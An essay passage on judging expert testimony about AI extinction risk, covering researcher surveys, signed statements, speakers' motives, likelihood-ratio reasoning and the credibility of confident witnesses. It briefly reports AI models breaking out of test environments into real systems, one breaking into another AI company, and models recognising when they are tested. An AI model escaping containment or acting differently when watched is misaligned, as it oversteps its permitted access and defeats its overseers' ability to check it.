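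*When experts disagree* (Coady, 2007) argues that agreement can have some value even without independence, and gives a qualified defence of weighing how many experts hold a view. This is more plausible when we consider how followers choose whom to follow. Someone who cannot test a safeguard may still be a good judge of who tests them well. If Yasmin has watched several researchers for years and now trusts only Xavier, her trust gives a stranger some evidence that he is reliable. Goldman's calculation leaves this evidence out because it starts from the assumption that Yasmin follows Xavier. The two philosophers' views are still fairly close, since Goldman accepts that partly dependent agreement can add weight. The reader therefore needs to know whether the followers took any care in choosing whom to trust.

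Coady also uses economists' work on information cascades, in which people choose one after another and can see earlier choices. Once the first few people have made the same choice, it can be reasonable for each later person to follow them, even against their own evidence. A long queue outside a restaurant may rest on the hunches of the first two people to arrive, so a passer-by learns little from its length.

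One extreme case of doubtful independence is a survey of AI models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered a question about extinction. The 10% figure may be interesting as a fact about the models, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the verdict of 241 independent experts, because developers train their models on much of the same writing. That writing almost certainly includes reports of how human researchers answered the same question.

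### What AI researchers say when someone asks them

That question comes from the best-known surveys of expert opinion on AI risk, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the organisers of the 2023 survey wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI research venues. Of these, 2,778 replied, or about 15%.

Respondents saw one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. Kestin and Soares give the results for the basic version, which 1,321 people answered. It asked how likely it was that further progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humankind. The median answer was 5%, meaning at least half the respondents said 5% or more. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. For example, the answers 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%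 and 63% have the same median and mean as the survey.

The wording of the question affected the answers. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%, but asking about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI systems gave a median of 10%. This is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random assignment should have made the groups similar. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that, depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The wording mattered even more for dates. The combined forecasts gave an even chance that machines would outperform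 people at every task by 2047, but did not give an even chance that every occupation would be automated until 2116. People with settled views would presumably not give dates 69 years apart for two such similar questions.

Of those contacted, 85% did not reply, and people who fear AI may have been more willing to take part. AI Impacts has a good answer. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, the organisers paid people to respond, and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had thought about those effects "a little" or "very little", the median was still 5%.

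This defence shows that committed worriers did not produce the 5%, but it also shows that people who could hardly remember thinking about the subject gave the typical answer. Such a person would probably not be much more likely to say "5%" if the risk was really high than if it was really low, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1. Many respondents will also have taken their impressions from the same few essays and interviews. The survey is therefore strong evidence of what AI researchers think but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is. AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates and says there is little reason to think them highly reliable. It values them mainly for refuting the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, and they are sufficient for that purpose.

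A survey from University College London seems to give a different result. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | About 20,000 authors from six leading AI venues | 99,516 authors of AI-related papers in an online archive, including people who apply AI in other fields |
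| Responses | 2,778 | 4,260 analysed |
| Question | How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Main result | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the version | Malicious use 10.6%, misuse 9.9%, misinformation 8.8%, existential risk 3% |

The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The 3% also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers, because they counted worries about "alignment and control" (whether AI will act on human values and stay under human control) as a separate category of 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities, as AI Impacts did, treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts objects that the London survey had a response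 rate of only 4%, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. A reader can confirm with a calculator that the higher figure counts the 7,595 people who started the survey, and the lower one counts the 4,260 whose answers the researchers used.

The AI Impacts figures have also changed as news sites repeated them. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* gave 5% as the mean prediction, when the mean was more than three times as high. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* reported a 5 percent chance of human extinction "according to over 1,500 different artificial intelligence researchers". It dropped the possibility that humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. It also dropped the spread of predictions, so the researchers appeared to agree on a number that many of them had not given.

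AI Impacts published the results of its 2024 survey in September 2026. Alexander (2026) summarised them the following month in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an essay arguing that AI companies' warnings are not a ploy to raise their share prices. Alexander reports that AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and 72% thought safety research should have higher priority. The summary is more careful than the earlier retellings because it quotes the question's full description of the outcome and does not turn the answers into a single agreed number.

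Alexander also does not say which version of the question his figure comes from. If over half gave at least 10%, the median must have been at least 10%, which looks like a doubling since 2023. But one version had already produced 51% in 2023, so the apparent rise may only reflect how the question was asked. He also leaves out the response rate, the median and the range of answers. His statement that current numbers would probably be higher is his own guess, but someone repeating the essay from memory could easily pass it on as a finding.

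A few weeks later, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This figure measures support for a policy, while the earlier "over half" was about a probability. By the new year, a reader who saw both may remember only that over half of AI researchers are alarmed.

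### Signatures and endorsements

In May 2023 the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety said in its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability, date or policy, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both honestly sign it.

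*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to a book that warns of extinction, reports that more than 300 AI scientists signed the statement. The number is hard to interpret because the list doesn't show how many people read the statement and declined to sign, or how many never saw it. A profession of many thousands might produce 300 signatures even if nearly all its members were sceptical. Like the surveys, the statement is good evidence against the claim that only outsiders worry about extinction, but poor evidence of how likely extinction is.

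The organisers said they wanted to make it easier to voice such concerns. If people did find this difficult, many researchers' earlier silence was not independent evidence of safety either. Each may have kept quiet partly because the others did, so Goldman's argument applies to reassurance as well as to alarm.

The same problem arose in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned publicly of human extinction. Others soon backed him. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, also affirmed Coxon's concern. A novice might count Coxon, Christiano and Hubinger as three experts.

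The agreement of Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano is probably worth more than one independent opinion but less than three. Hubinger and Coxon worked at the same company and may have been looking at the same internal evidence, though Hubinger could have checked it and disagreed. Christiano had been warning of catastrophe for years, and Alexander quotes an earlier estimate of his of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. A reader who had already taken that view into account should not count it again because Christiano repeated it in support of Coxon, but the timing was new. The people in this debate also share a lot of history. In 2017 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, described OpenAI's safety team as consisting so far of himself and Christiano. Colleagues can influence each other long after they part, but Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and has had years to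 change his mind.

A novice can ask each endorser what would have led them to disagree. If an endorser can point to an experiment that might have come out the other way, that is a reason to count their opinion separately. An endorser who says only that Coxon, who made the claim, is brilliant gives a reason to listen to Coxon but adds no independent support.

### Which experts, and what does their disagreement show?

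AI Impacts counts people who publish at leading AI venues as experts. Such a person may know a lot about training a model to recognise tumours but no more than an attentive newspaper reader about whether governments would manage to shut down a dangerous system. Judging the risk of extinction requires knowledge of computer security, economics and politics as well as machine learning, and nobody is an expert in all of these.

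People who specialise in AI risk have thought about the question for longer, but many of them chose the subject because they were already worried, so they partly agreed before they began. This kind of selection can have a large effect. Before Soares spoke at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was about 50%, ten times the researchers' 5%, and Kestin and Soares attribute part of the gap to who chose to attend. Among AI researchers in general, selection may instead favour optimists, since people seldom devote a career to a technology they expect to end in disaster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of researchers may include too many who are optimistic about the field's potential. It adds that even knowledgeable experts have no track record of predicting general AI, so it is hard to know how far to rely on their numbers.

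Staff at the leading companies can see systems that nobody else can, but they also have money at stake. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The university researchers were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. The company researchers may have seen evidence that the academics had not, in which case their agreement with each other deserves weight. They may also agree because they have spent years among colleagues who believe the same thing. The interviews cannot separate these explanations, and an outsider can only look for results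 that the company researchers are willing to publish.

Some apparent disagreements arise because people are answering different questions. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three estimates of extinction risk made in the autumn of 2026. Hubinger put it above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, though the cited statement gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure is the highest, but it doesn't account for how likely that condition is. If he thought there was a 90% chance of regulation that would remove the danger, his overall estimate for the three years would be 7%.

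Experts also adjust their estimates in response to each other's opinions. Alexander gives Hinton's estimate as between 10% and 50%, while *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* gives it as over 50%. Hinton has explained that his own assessment is above 50%, but that he often gives a lower figure to allow for other people's opinions. This is sensible, but if many experts do the same, their published estimates will cluster, and a novice will mistake this for separate inquiries arriving at similar answers.

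Leading experts still disagree after all this. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for the work behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe, while LeCun dismisses the idea. At least one of them is badly wrong, so eminence alone cannot justify near-certainty either way. Their disagreement doesn't show that the truth lies halfway between them, or that the majority is right. It is also a poor guide to what anyone should do, because someone who puts the risk at 5% might support the same precautions as someone who puts it at 50%.

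*But experts don't all agree about the risks!* argues that expert disagreement about AI risk is itself a worrying sign, because experts in a mature field do not disagree like this about how their machines work. Immaturity in a field is usually reassuring, since physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter could not have built a nuclear bomb. AI is different, in the paper's view, because companies "grow" powerful systems through training without understanding how they work inside. The argument shows that a lack of consensus does not prove there is nothing to fear, but it is weaker as a reason for alarm. An immature field is dangerous only if its engineers will build systems they cannot control before they learn how to control them, and experts disagree about whether that will happen with AI.

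## How much should a speaker's motives count?

Experts who reach the same view independently may still all have something to gain by stating it. Sperber and colleagues consider a speaker's motives a bigger problem than the speaker's ignorance. Some sceptics say AI companies warn of extinction to make their products look powerful, while people who fear AI say the same companies call their products safe in order to sell them.

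### How people respond to motives

Children start to take motives into account early. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, report three studies of children aged three to five. Three-year-olds already preferred a kind speaker's word to a mean speaker's. Children did not understand until age four that a speaker whom the experimenters called a liar was saying something false. At around four, they also began to recognise lies from someone who meant to deceive them, and they kept improving at this until about six.

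Outside the laboratory, listeners are rarely told that a speaker is a liar, so they have to infer the speaker's motives. *Why should I trust you?* (Stengelin, Grueneisen and Tomasello, 2018) tested whether 95 children could infer a puppet's motive from the rules of a game. Each child had to guess which of two boxes held a ball, and the puppet, which had seen where the ball was, whispered a wrong hint. For some children, the puppet was a partner that won a sticker only if the child did. For the others, it was a competitor that won only if the child guessed wrong. None of the 24 five-year-olds and one of the 24 seven-year-olds with a partner mistrusted the hint, compared with six of 23 five-year-olds and 11 of 24 seven-year-olds with a competitor. More than half of the seven-year-olds with a competitor therefore believed it, even though it had just said that it hoped to win a sticker. After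 one bad hint, nearly all the seven-year-olds stopped trusting the puppet, including 21 of the 24 with a partner, which had no reason to deceive them.

Older children also apply this reasoning to what they hear about other people. If two runners finish a race too close together for anyone to tell who won, the one who says "I won" has an obvious motive that the one who says "I lost" lacks. In *The Development of Cynicism* (Mills and Keil, 2005), children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade heard stories with similarly unclear endings. The older ones discounted claims that served the speaker and accepted claims that went against the speaker's interest. In a second experiment, the researchers asked children why somebody might make a false claim that served them. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, even six-year-olds tended to call such a claim a lie, but only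 12-year-olds often thought that wishful thinking might have biased the speaker unconsciously.

Adults are also more persuaded by people who argue against their own interest. In an experiment published in 1966 by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, students read an argument about how much power the courts should have, attributed to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that the courts should have less power, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued that they should have more.

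In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two biases a speaker may have: a knowledge bias, which is a one-sided view of the facts due to their background, and a reporting bias, which is an unwillingness to tell a particular audience what they think. In their experiments, people read a politician's speech against a company that was polluting a river. The speech persuaded them more when they had expected the politician to side with business, either because of his background or because he was speaking to business supporters.

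Evidence is mixed on whether listeners benefit when speakers have to disclose their motives. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure by asking volunteers to guess the value of jars of coins they had seen briefly from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When the experimenters told the guessers about this incentive, these advisers suggested values about $4 higher on average than advisers whose incentive stayed secret, and the guesses rose by a little over $1. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. The same team found similar effects in experiments published in 2011. Disclosure worked better in 2014 research by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, in which advisers could turn down a conflict of interest beforehand. Advisers who knew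 they would have to disclose the conflict mostly turned it down, and gave better advice.

### What a motive does to the evidence

The guessers needed to know how much to discount the advice, which can be worked out with likelihood ratios. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI company benefits when people think its technology is powerful. It would warn the public with probability 0.8 if a danger were real and 0.6 if it were not, so its warning is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.3, times as likely if the danger is real. One of its employees would have to give up valuable shares to speak out, and would do so with probability 0.4 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. The employee's warning has a ratio of 4, even though the employee is only half as likely as the company to warn of a real danger.

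| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | A reader who began at 10% ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that gains by warning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 13% |
| Employee who gives up shares to warn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 31% |
| Speaker who would warn regardless | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |

If a speaker would give the warning whatever the facts, a reader who started at 10% has no reason to change that estimate. It shouldn't fall, because a motive to make a claim does not make the claim false. A locksmith who tells every customer that their lock is weak will sometimes be right. People often mistakenly become more confident that a claim is wrong when they hear that someone profits from it.

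Silence is also evidence. If the company in the example said nothing, the reader's estimate should fall from 10% to about 5%, because a company that likes to warn would probably have done so if the danger were real. The employee's silence should lower the estimate only to about 7%, since most employees would keep their shares and say nothing whether or not the danger were real.

A motive matters only if it changes how likely the speaker is to make the claim when it is false. A company might gain a lot from a false warning but still be unlikely to give one, perhaps because outsiders could easily expose it. If its chance of giving a false warning were 0.2 instead of 0.6, its ratio would be 4, the same as the employee's. Motives also matter less when the speaker provides something the listener can check. If the locksmith opens the lock with a hairpin in front of the customer, the customer no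 longer needs to consider the locksmith's income. But the locksmith may have chosen the only weak lock in the house, just as a company can choose which test results to publish.

### Are the companies' warnings marketing?

AI companies' warnings became more dire during 2026, and critics suggested several ways the companies might benefit from them. Warning that a product could kill everyone may help sell it by implying that it is capable enough for office work. Talk of extinction may also distract people from harms that AI is already causing. According to Alexander, the most popular theory is that the companies want legislators to conclude that only a few large, well-connected firms can handle the technology. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence produces rules that serve it at the public's expense.

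The critics' best case, which accuses no one of lying, comes from Serazio (2026), a professor of communication. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, he argues that the risks can be real and the warnings can still be advertising, "intentional or not". OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Serazio thinks investors will pay such prices only for an enormously powerful technology, and that warning it could end civilisation makes it sound that powerful.

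This argument can go further than Serazio takes it. Founders who expect AI to transform the world will attract money and talented engineers more easily than founders who expect it to be a useful office tool. Even if no one plans it, the leading companies will therefore tend to have leaders who sincerely believe that AI is immensely powerful and dangerous, whether or not they are right.

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. He complains that journalists repeat percentages without asking for evidence, and that the companies issuing the warnings keep their training data secret. But he also believes that AI could help to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and he worries that people who have learned to suspect that every warning is meant to help sell shares will ignore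 these dangers too.

A lawsuit in a federal court in California raises a similar suspicion. As CBS News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026), it alleges that the four companies broke competition law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown of AI development, and that their subscribers would get less for their money as a result. According to the lawsuit, most of this coordination took place on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the whole industry to cooperate on slowing down. A joint slowdown could well benefit the companies, since each spends heavily to keep up with the others. But companies that feared the technology would also propose a joint slowdown, because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. The proposal is therefore weak evidence of which motive the companies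 have.

The suggested motives also conflict. Fear can sell a product only if customers are not frightened enough to want it banned, but a company that hopes to shape the law needs legislators to take the danger very seriously.

Alexander replies that all these theories are clearly false. He first argues that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, citing Hinton, Bengio and the survey of mostly academic researchers. He also points to people who left the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

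Alexander's other main argument is that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. A 62-page record shows Amodei discussing the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and he hoped they could cooperate instead. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid such a race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. This history makes it hard to believe that Amodei invented the idea in his 2026 essay for a share sale.

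Part of the first argument needs correcting. Alexander says neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but in the same passage he says Hinton quit a job at Google to speak out. Hinton was an insider who left, like Kokotajlo, although at 75 he was giving up less of his career. The interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger also showed that company and university researchers disagree about some things.

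The early warnings are strong evidence that the leaders mean what they say, but much weaker evidence that they are right, because people who found AI companies are not a random sample. Someone who thought in 2013 that superintelligence was a fantasy was unlikely to spend the next decade trying to build it. In Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's terms, Alexander answers the charge of reporting bias well but hardly answers the charge of knowledge bias. Nor can a belief that Amodei has held since 2013 explain why his company's warnings became louder in the year it planned to sell shares. The cause may have been the share sale, the rapid progress of the technology that year, or both.

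Alexander and Serazio therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Alexander gives strong evidence against a plot, but Serazio's argument doesn't depend on one. Serazio thinks company warnings are sincere, but that companies would probably have issued them even if the danger weren't real. That makes the warnings weak evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. A reader who accepts this should look for warnings that go against the speaker's interests.

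### What Jacob Coxon gave up

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 seems to be a warning of this kind. In posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives". He said that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

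The Axios journalist Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Anthropic employees have to stay for six months before they own any of the shares they have earned, and that Coxon left after four. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Giving up the shares is good evidence of sincerity, and it counts against the idea that he was helping Anthropic to sell itself.

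Other details weaken the evidence a little. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his former employer. If alarming talk raises the value of AI companies, he could benefit from it, though he would lose if his warning led to strict limits on the industry. He also gained an enormous audience, which some people would value more than money. Suppose these rewards double the chance that an employee like the one in the table would warn of a nonexistent danger, from 0.1 to 0.2. The ratio then falls from 4 to 2, and a reader who began at 10% ends at 18% instead of 31%.

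The public hears only about employees who speak out, which creates a selection problem. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each independently has a 0.4% chance of resigning with a public warning if the danger is real and a 0.1% chance if it is not. For any employee picked in advance, the ratio is still 4. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 resigns with a warning is about 98% if the danger is real and 63% if it is not, so the news that somebody has done so has a ratio of only about 1.6. Alexander says that dozens of people have left to raise the alarm, which is stronger evidence than a single case, but a reader would also want to know how many of their colleagues saw the same things and stayed.

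A sacrifice also doesn't show what the speaker knows. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He expected competitive pressure to lead to cut corners later, and worried that AI models had become harder to monitor. For example, he said it was now an everyday fact that models recognise when someone is testing them. Other people with access to the models can check that claim. His prediction about extinction is a judgement, and giving up money for a judgement does not make it more accurate. The length of his experience is also easy to get wrong. The headline of the Associated Press article *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to three years of working "at the lab", but the article says those years covered both Anthropic and OpenAI.

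*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger backed Coxon without resigning from Anthropic, and added that the company had no plan yet. Jones treats his warning as more criti-hype. But while telling investors that its technology is powerful might help a company sell shares, an admission that it has no plan is hard to explain as salesmanship and so deserves more weight, though Hubinger may simply have felt secure enough in his job to say it.

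### The companies' warnings as evidence against them

In November 2026, four nonprofit organisations used company leaders' own warnings about AI in a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They sued in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. It also quotes Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon" and Sam Altman's 2015 view that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. The complaint says that the companies "are not wrong", and that science and independent experts support them.

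The quotations are better evidence of danger if the leaders were speaking against their own interest. If the critics are right that fear sells AI, the warnings served that interest and are poor evidence. The nonprofits therefore need something like Alexander's account of the warnings, although they are suing the companies and his essay defends the companies against an accusation. The dates in the complaint support his account, because Musk made his remark in October 2014 and Altman wrote about the threat from superhuman AI in February 2015, before the two helped to found OpenAI that December. However, Altman already had commercial interests in 2015. He ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and he followed his prediction about the end of the world by saying that there would be great companies in the meantime.

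The lawsuit is also evidence against the theory that the warnings are a clever strategy. Companies that describe their products as a threat to humanity give their opponents material for a case that could shut down their main business. The companies could easily have foreseen this risk, even if they thought it was worth taking.

One of the complaint's quotations comes from a document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed an updated version two days before the nonprofits sued. It says that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be more than the whole insurance industry could cover. Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, because investors can sue if they leave out something important. That makes the statement hard to call advertising. But it is also weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because Anthropic's lawyers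 would probably have wanted to include it even if they thought one very unlikely.

The nonprofits also have interests, which may have influenced what they quoted. Their complaint says that Amodei puts the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, gives the rest of his estimate, a 75% chance that it goes well. The figures are equivalent but leave different impressions. The complaint also lists Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among the leaders who have warned of danger, but quotes him only as saying that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", including keeping it under human control. His statement is much milder than Altman's prediction, and a reader who counts both as warnings of catastrophe will overestimate how much the leaders agree.

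### Reassurances, campaigners and critics

Companies have at least as strong a motive to reassure as to warn. A company about to release a model will almost always say the model is safe enough. Suppose the chance of the company saying so is 95% if the model is safe and 80% if it is not. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance of serious danger should then lower that estimate only to about 9%.

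A company's motive depends on what it is talking about. It may look important if it says that AI in general could one day threaten humanity, but it gains much less by admitting a serious fault in its current model. Admissions about current products are therefore usually stronger evidence than warnings about the distant future. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. These announcements were embarrassing and described events that other people could investigate. They are better evidence of the events than of the companies' honesty, because OpenAI's models had broken into another AI company, which could have disclosed the break-in itself.

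People who reassure the public about AI often have a stake in it. Alexander mentions that LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. This is a fair point, but Alexander should apply the test he applies to Amodei and ask whether LeCun held the same view before he had the company. He did, although he was working for Meta at the time. LeCun's record supports his sincerity, just as Amodei's record supports his, but it leaves open the same question about who goes into AI in the first place. Governments have motives too. President Trump wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and a government with that goal has a reason to play down dangers that would justify slowing down.

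Campaigners against AI need supporters and money. Pull the Plug, the campaign that published Jones's article about self-promotion, asks its readers for donations and invites them to a march. The groups that sued in November say that the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other work, a claim that helps their legal case. *Why ai evaluation regimes are bad* argues that even outside testers are not independent of the AI companies, but it comes from a campaigner whose own organisation uses experts' warnings more than test results.

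Academics depend less on AI companies' sales, but they compete for grants and attention. A professor who has spent ten years telling audiences that extinction is a fantasy, or that it is close, will find it embarrassing to change position. Funders can affect a whole field without asking anyone to lie. If a foundation pays for research on catastrophic risks, more people will study those risks, and researchers who find them unimportant may have to look for money elsewhere. The same happens when a technology company pays for research into the benefits of its products. Critics of AI hype have careers to think about too, and Serazio mentions his latest book in his article about other people's sales pitches.

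Few of these people are likely to be lying, and most of their motives are weak. But people don't look equally hard for everyone's motives. *Developing the Bias Blind Spot* found that children as young as seven, like adults, rated other people as more likely than themselves to behave in biased ways. The researchers think this happens because people look for their own bias by examining their thoughts, where it often leaves no trace. Readers who are frightened of AI will readily notice that LeCun owns a company, while other readers will notice that Anthropic was about to sell shares. It helps to ask what you would think of the same motive if the speaker had said the opposite.

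### When every expert has an interest

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero thinks most writing about how to judge experts underestimates the problem of motives. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, he describes "strategic expertise contexts", in which an expert knows much more than a listener, both know this, and their interests differ enough to give the listener some reason for doubt. Patients are often in this position with doctors, as are car owners with mechanics, and so is nearly everyone who hears an AI safety claim.

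Philosophers have often discussed testimony by imagining a stranger who gives directions. The stranger has no reason to lie, and it seems reasonable to believe them unless something looks wrong. Guerrero argues that this default does not extend to experts with interests of their own. Their expertise makes them better informed, but it also makes it harder for a listener to notice when they mislead. Even if such an expert tells the truth, a listener who simply accepts it has been lucky, because they would have believed a false claim just as readily. Guerrero concludes that the listener does not know the claim is true, at least until they have looked into the expert's incentives, honesty and record.

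This is a demanding standard for knowledge, but testimony that falls short of it can still help someone who only wants to adjust a probability. A company's warning with a ratio of 1.3, for example, justifies a slightly higher estimate of a danger's probability, even though it does not give the reader knowledge that the danger exists.

Guerrero describes one case in which a listener should give an expert's testimony no weight. The expert says something only because somebody is paying for it, and whoever is paying would want people to believe it whether or not it was true. The last row of the table shows this kind of speaker. Most cases are less clear. Experts may also want fame or influence, which do not always lead them away from the truth, since the best way to become famous in a field may be to get things right.

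Disclosure cannot solve this problem, even if speakers do not respond to it by exaggerating. Guerrero points out that everyone already knows that a salesperson wants to make a sale. Learning that one of two experts has a larger stake may help a listener, but if every expert has a stake, the listener cannot tell from disclosure whether to believe any of them. Everyone knows that Anthropic sells AI, and people still argue about its warnings.

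He suggests looking at how experts behave, because non-experts can sometimes spot signs of dishonesty. Experts may misrepresent their opponents, refuse to share their data or methods, claim expertise in subjects they have not studied, or repeat a refuted claim without answering the refutation. Jones's complaint about secret training data is an example of the refusal to share, and it applies whether the companies are warning or reassuring the public.

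Agreement among experts can also help, but Guerrero insists that it helps only if their incentives differ. If ten companies that sell a product all call it safe, they may agree only because they all profit from selling it. Their claim would be more credible if their competitors, their customers and people suing them agreed. On AI, the November lawsuit comes close to this, because nonprofits that want to stop the companies agree with many of the companies' leaders that the technology could cause a catastrophe. But the nonprofits rely partly on those leaders' statements, so the two views are not fully independent.

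Guerrero's last suggestion is to change experts' incentives so that they lose if they are wrong. His example is the officials responsible for preparing China Southern Airlines' computers for the year 2000, when many people feared that old software would fail. They were on one of the airline's planes at midnight, which gave them an excellent reason to make sure the systems worked. Passengers could see this incentive without understanding the software.

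AI executives' personal stake in safety is less reassuring than the officials' was, even though a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the executives too. The officials had little to gain from a risky flight, whereas executives could become extremely rich if AI goes well and would bear only a tiny part of the harm if it goes badly. The airline's passengers could also see within hours whether the officials had been right. Even with their own lives at stake, though, the officials could only be as careful as their understanding allowed. Someone who mistakenly believed that the software was fixed would also have boarded the plane.

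## Does a speaker's confidence show that they know?

The airline officials staked their lives on their work. Most people who make public claims stake only their reputations, and they stake more the more confident they sound. This gives listeners some reason to believe a confident speaker, because someone who knew little would be taking a big risk. But the risk is real only if people find out about mistakes, and it can take years to find out that someone was wrong about AI.

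### Two accounts of how listeners treat confidence

One account is that people use a confidence heuristic, treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisors, who gave the probability that each of several stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated (their probabilities roughly matched how often they were right), and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor.

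The other account is that people trust confidence only until they can compare it with results. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with invented court cases in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) describes the work in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. Forty-eight students read a transcript in which a key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. When the witness made no mistake, students found the sure witness more credible. In half of the versions, the witness made a mistake, saying that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students who read these versions found the sure witness less credible than the uncertain one.

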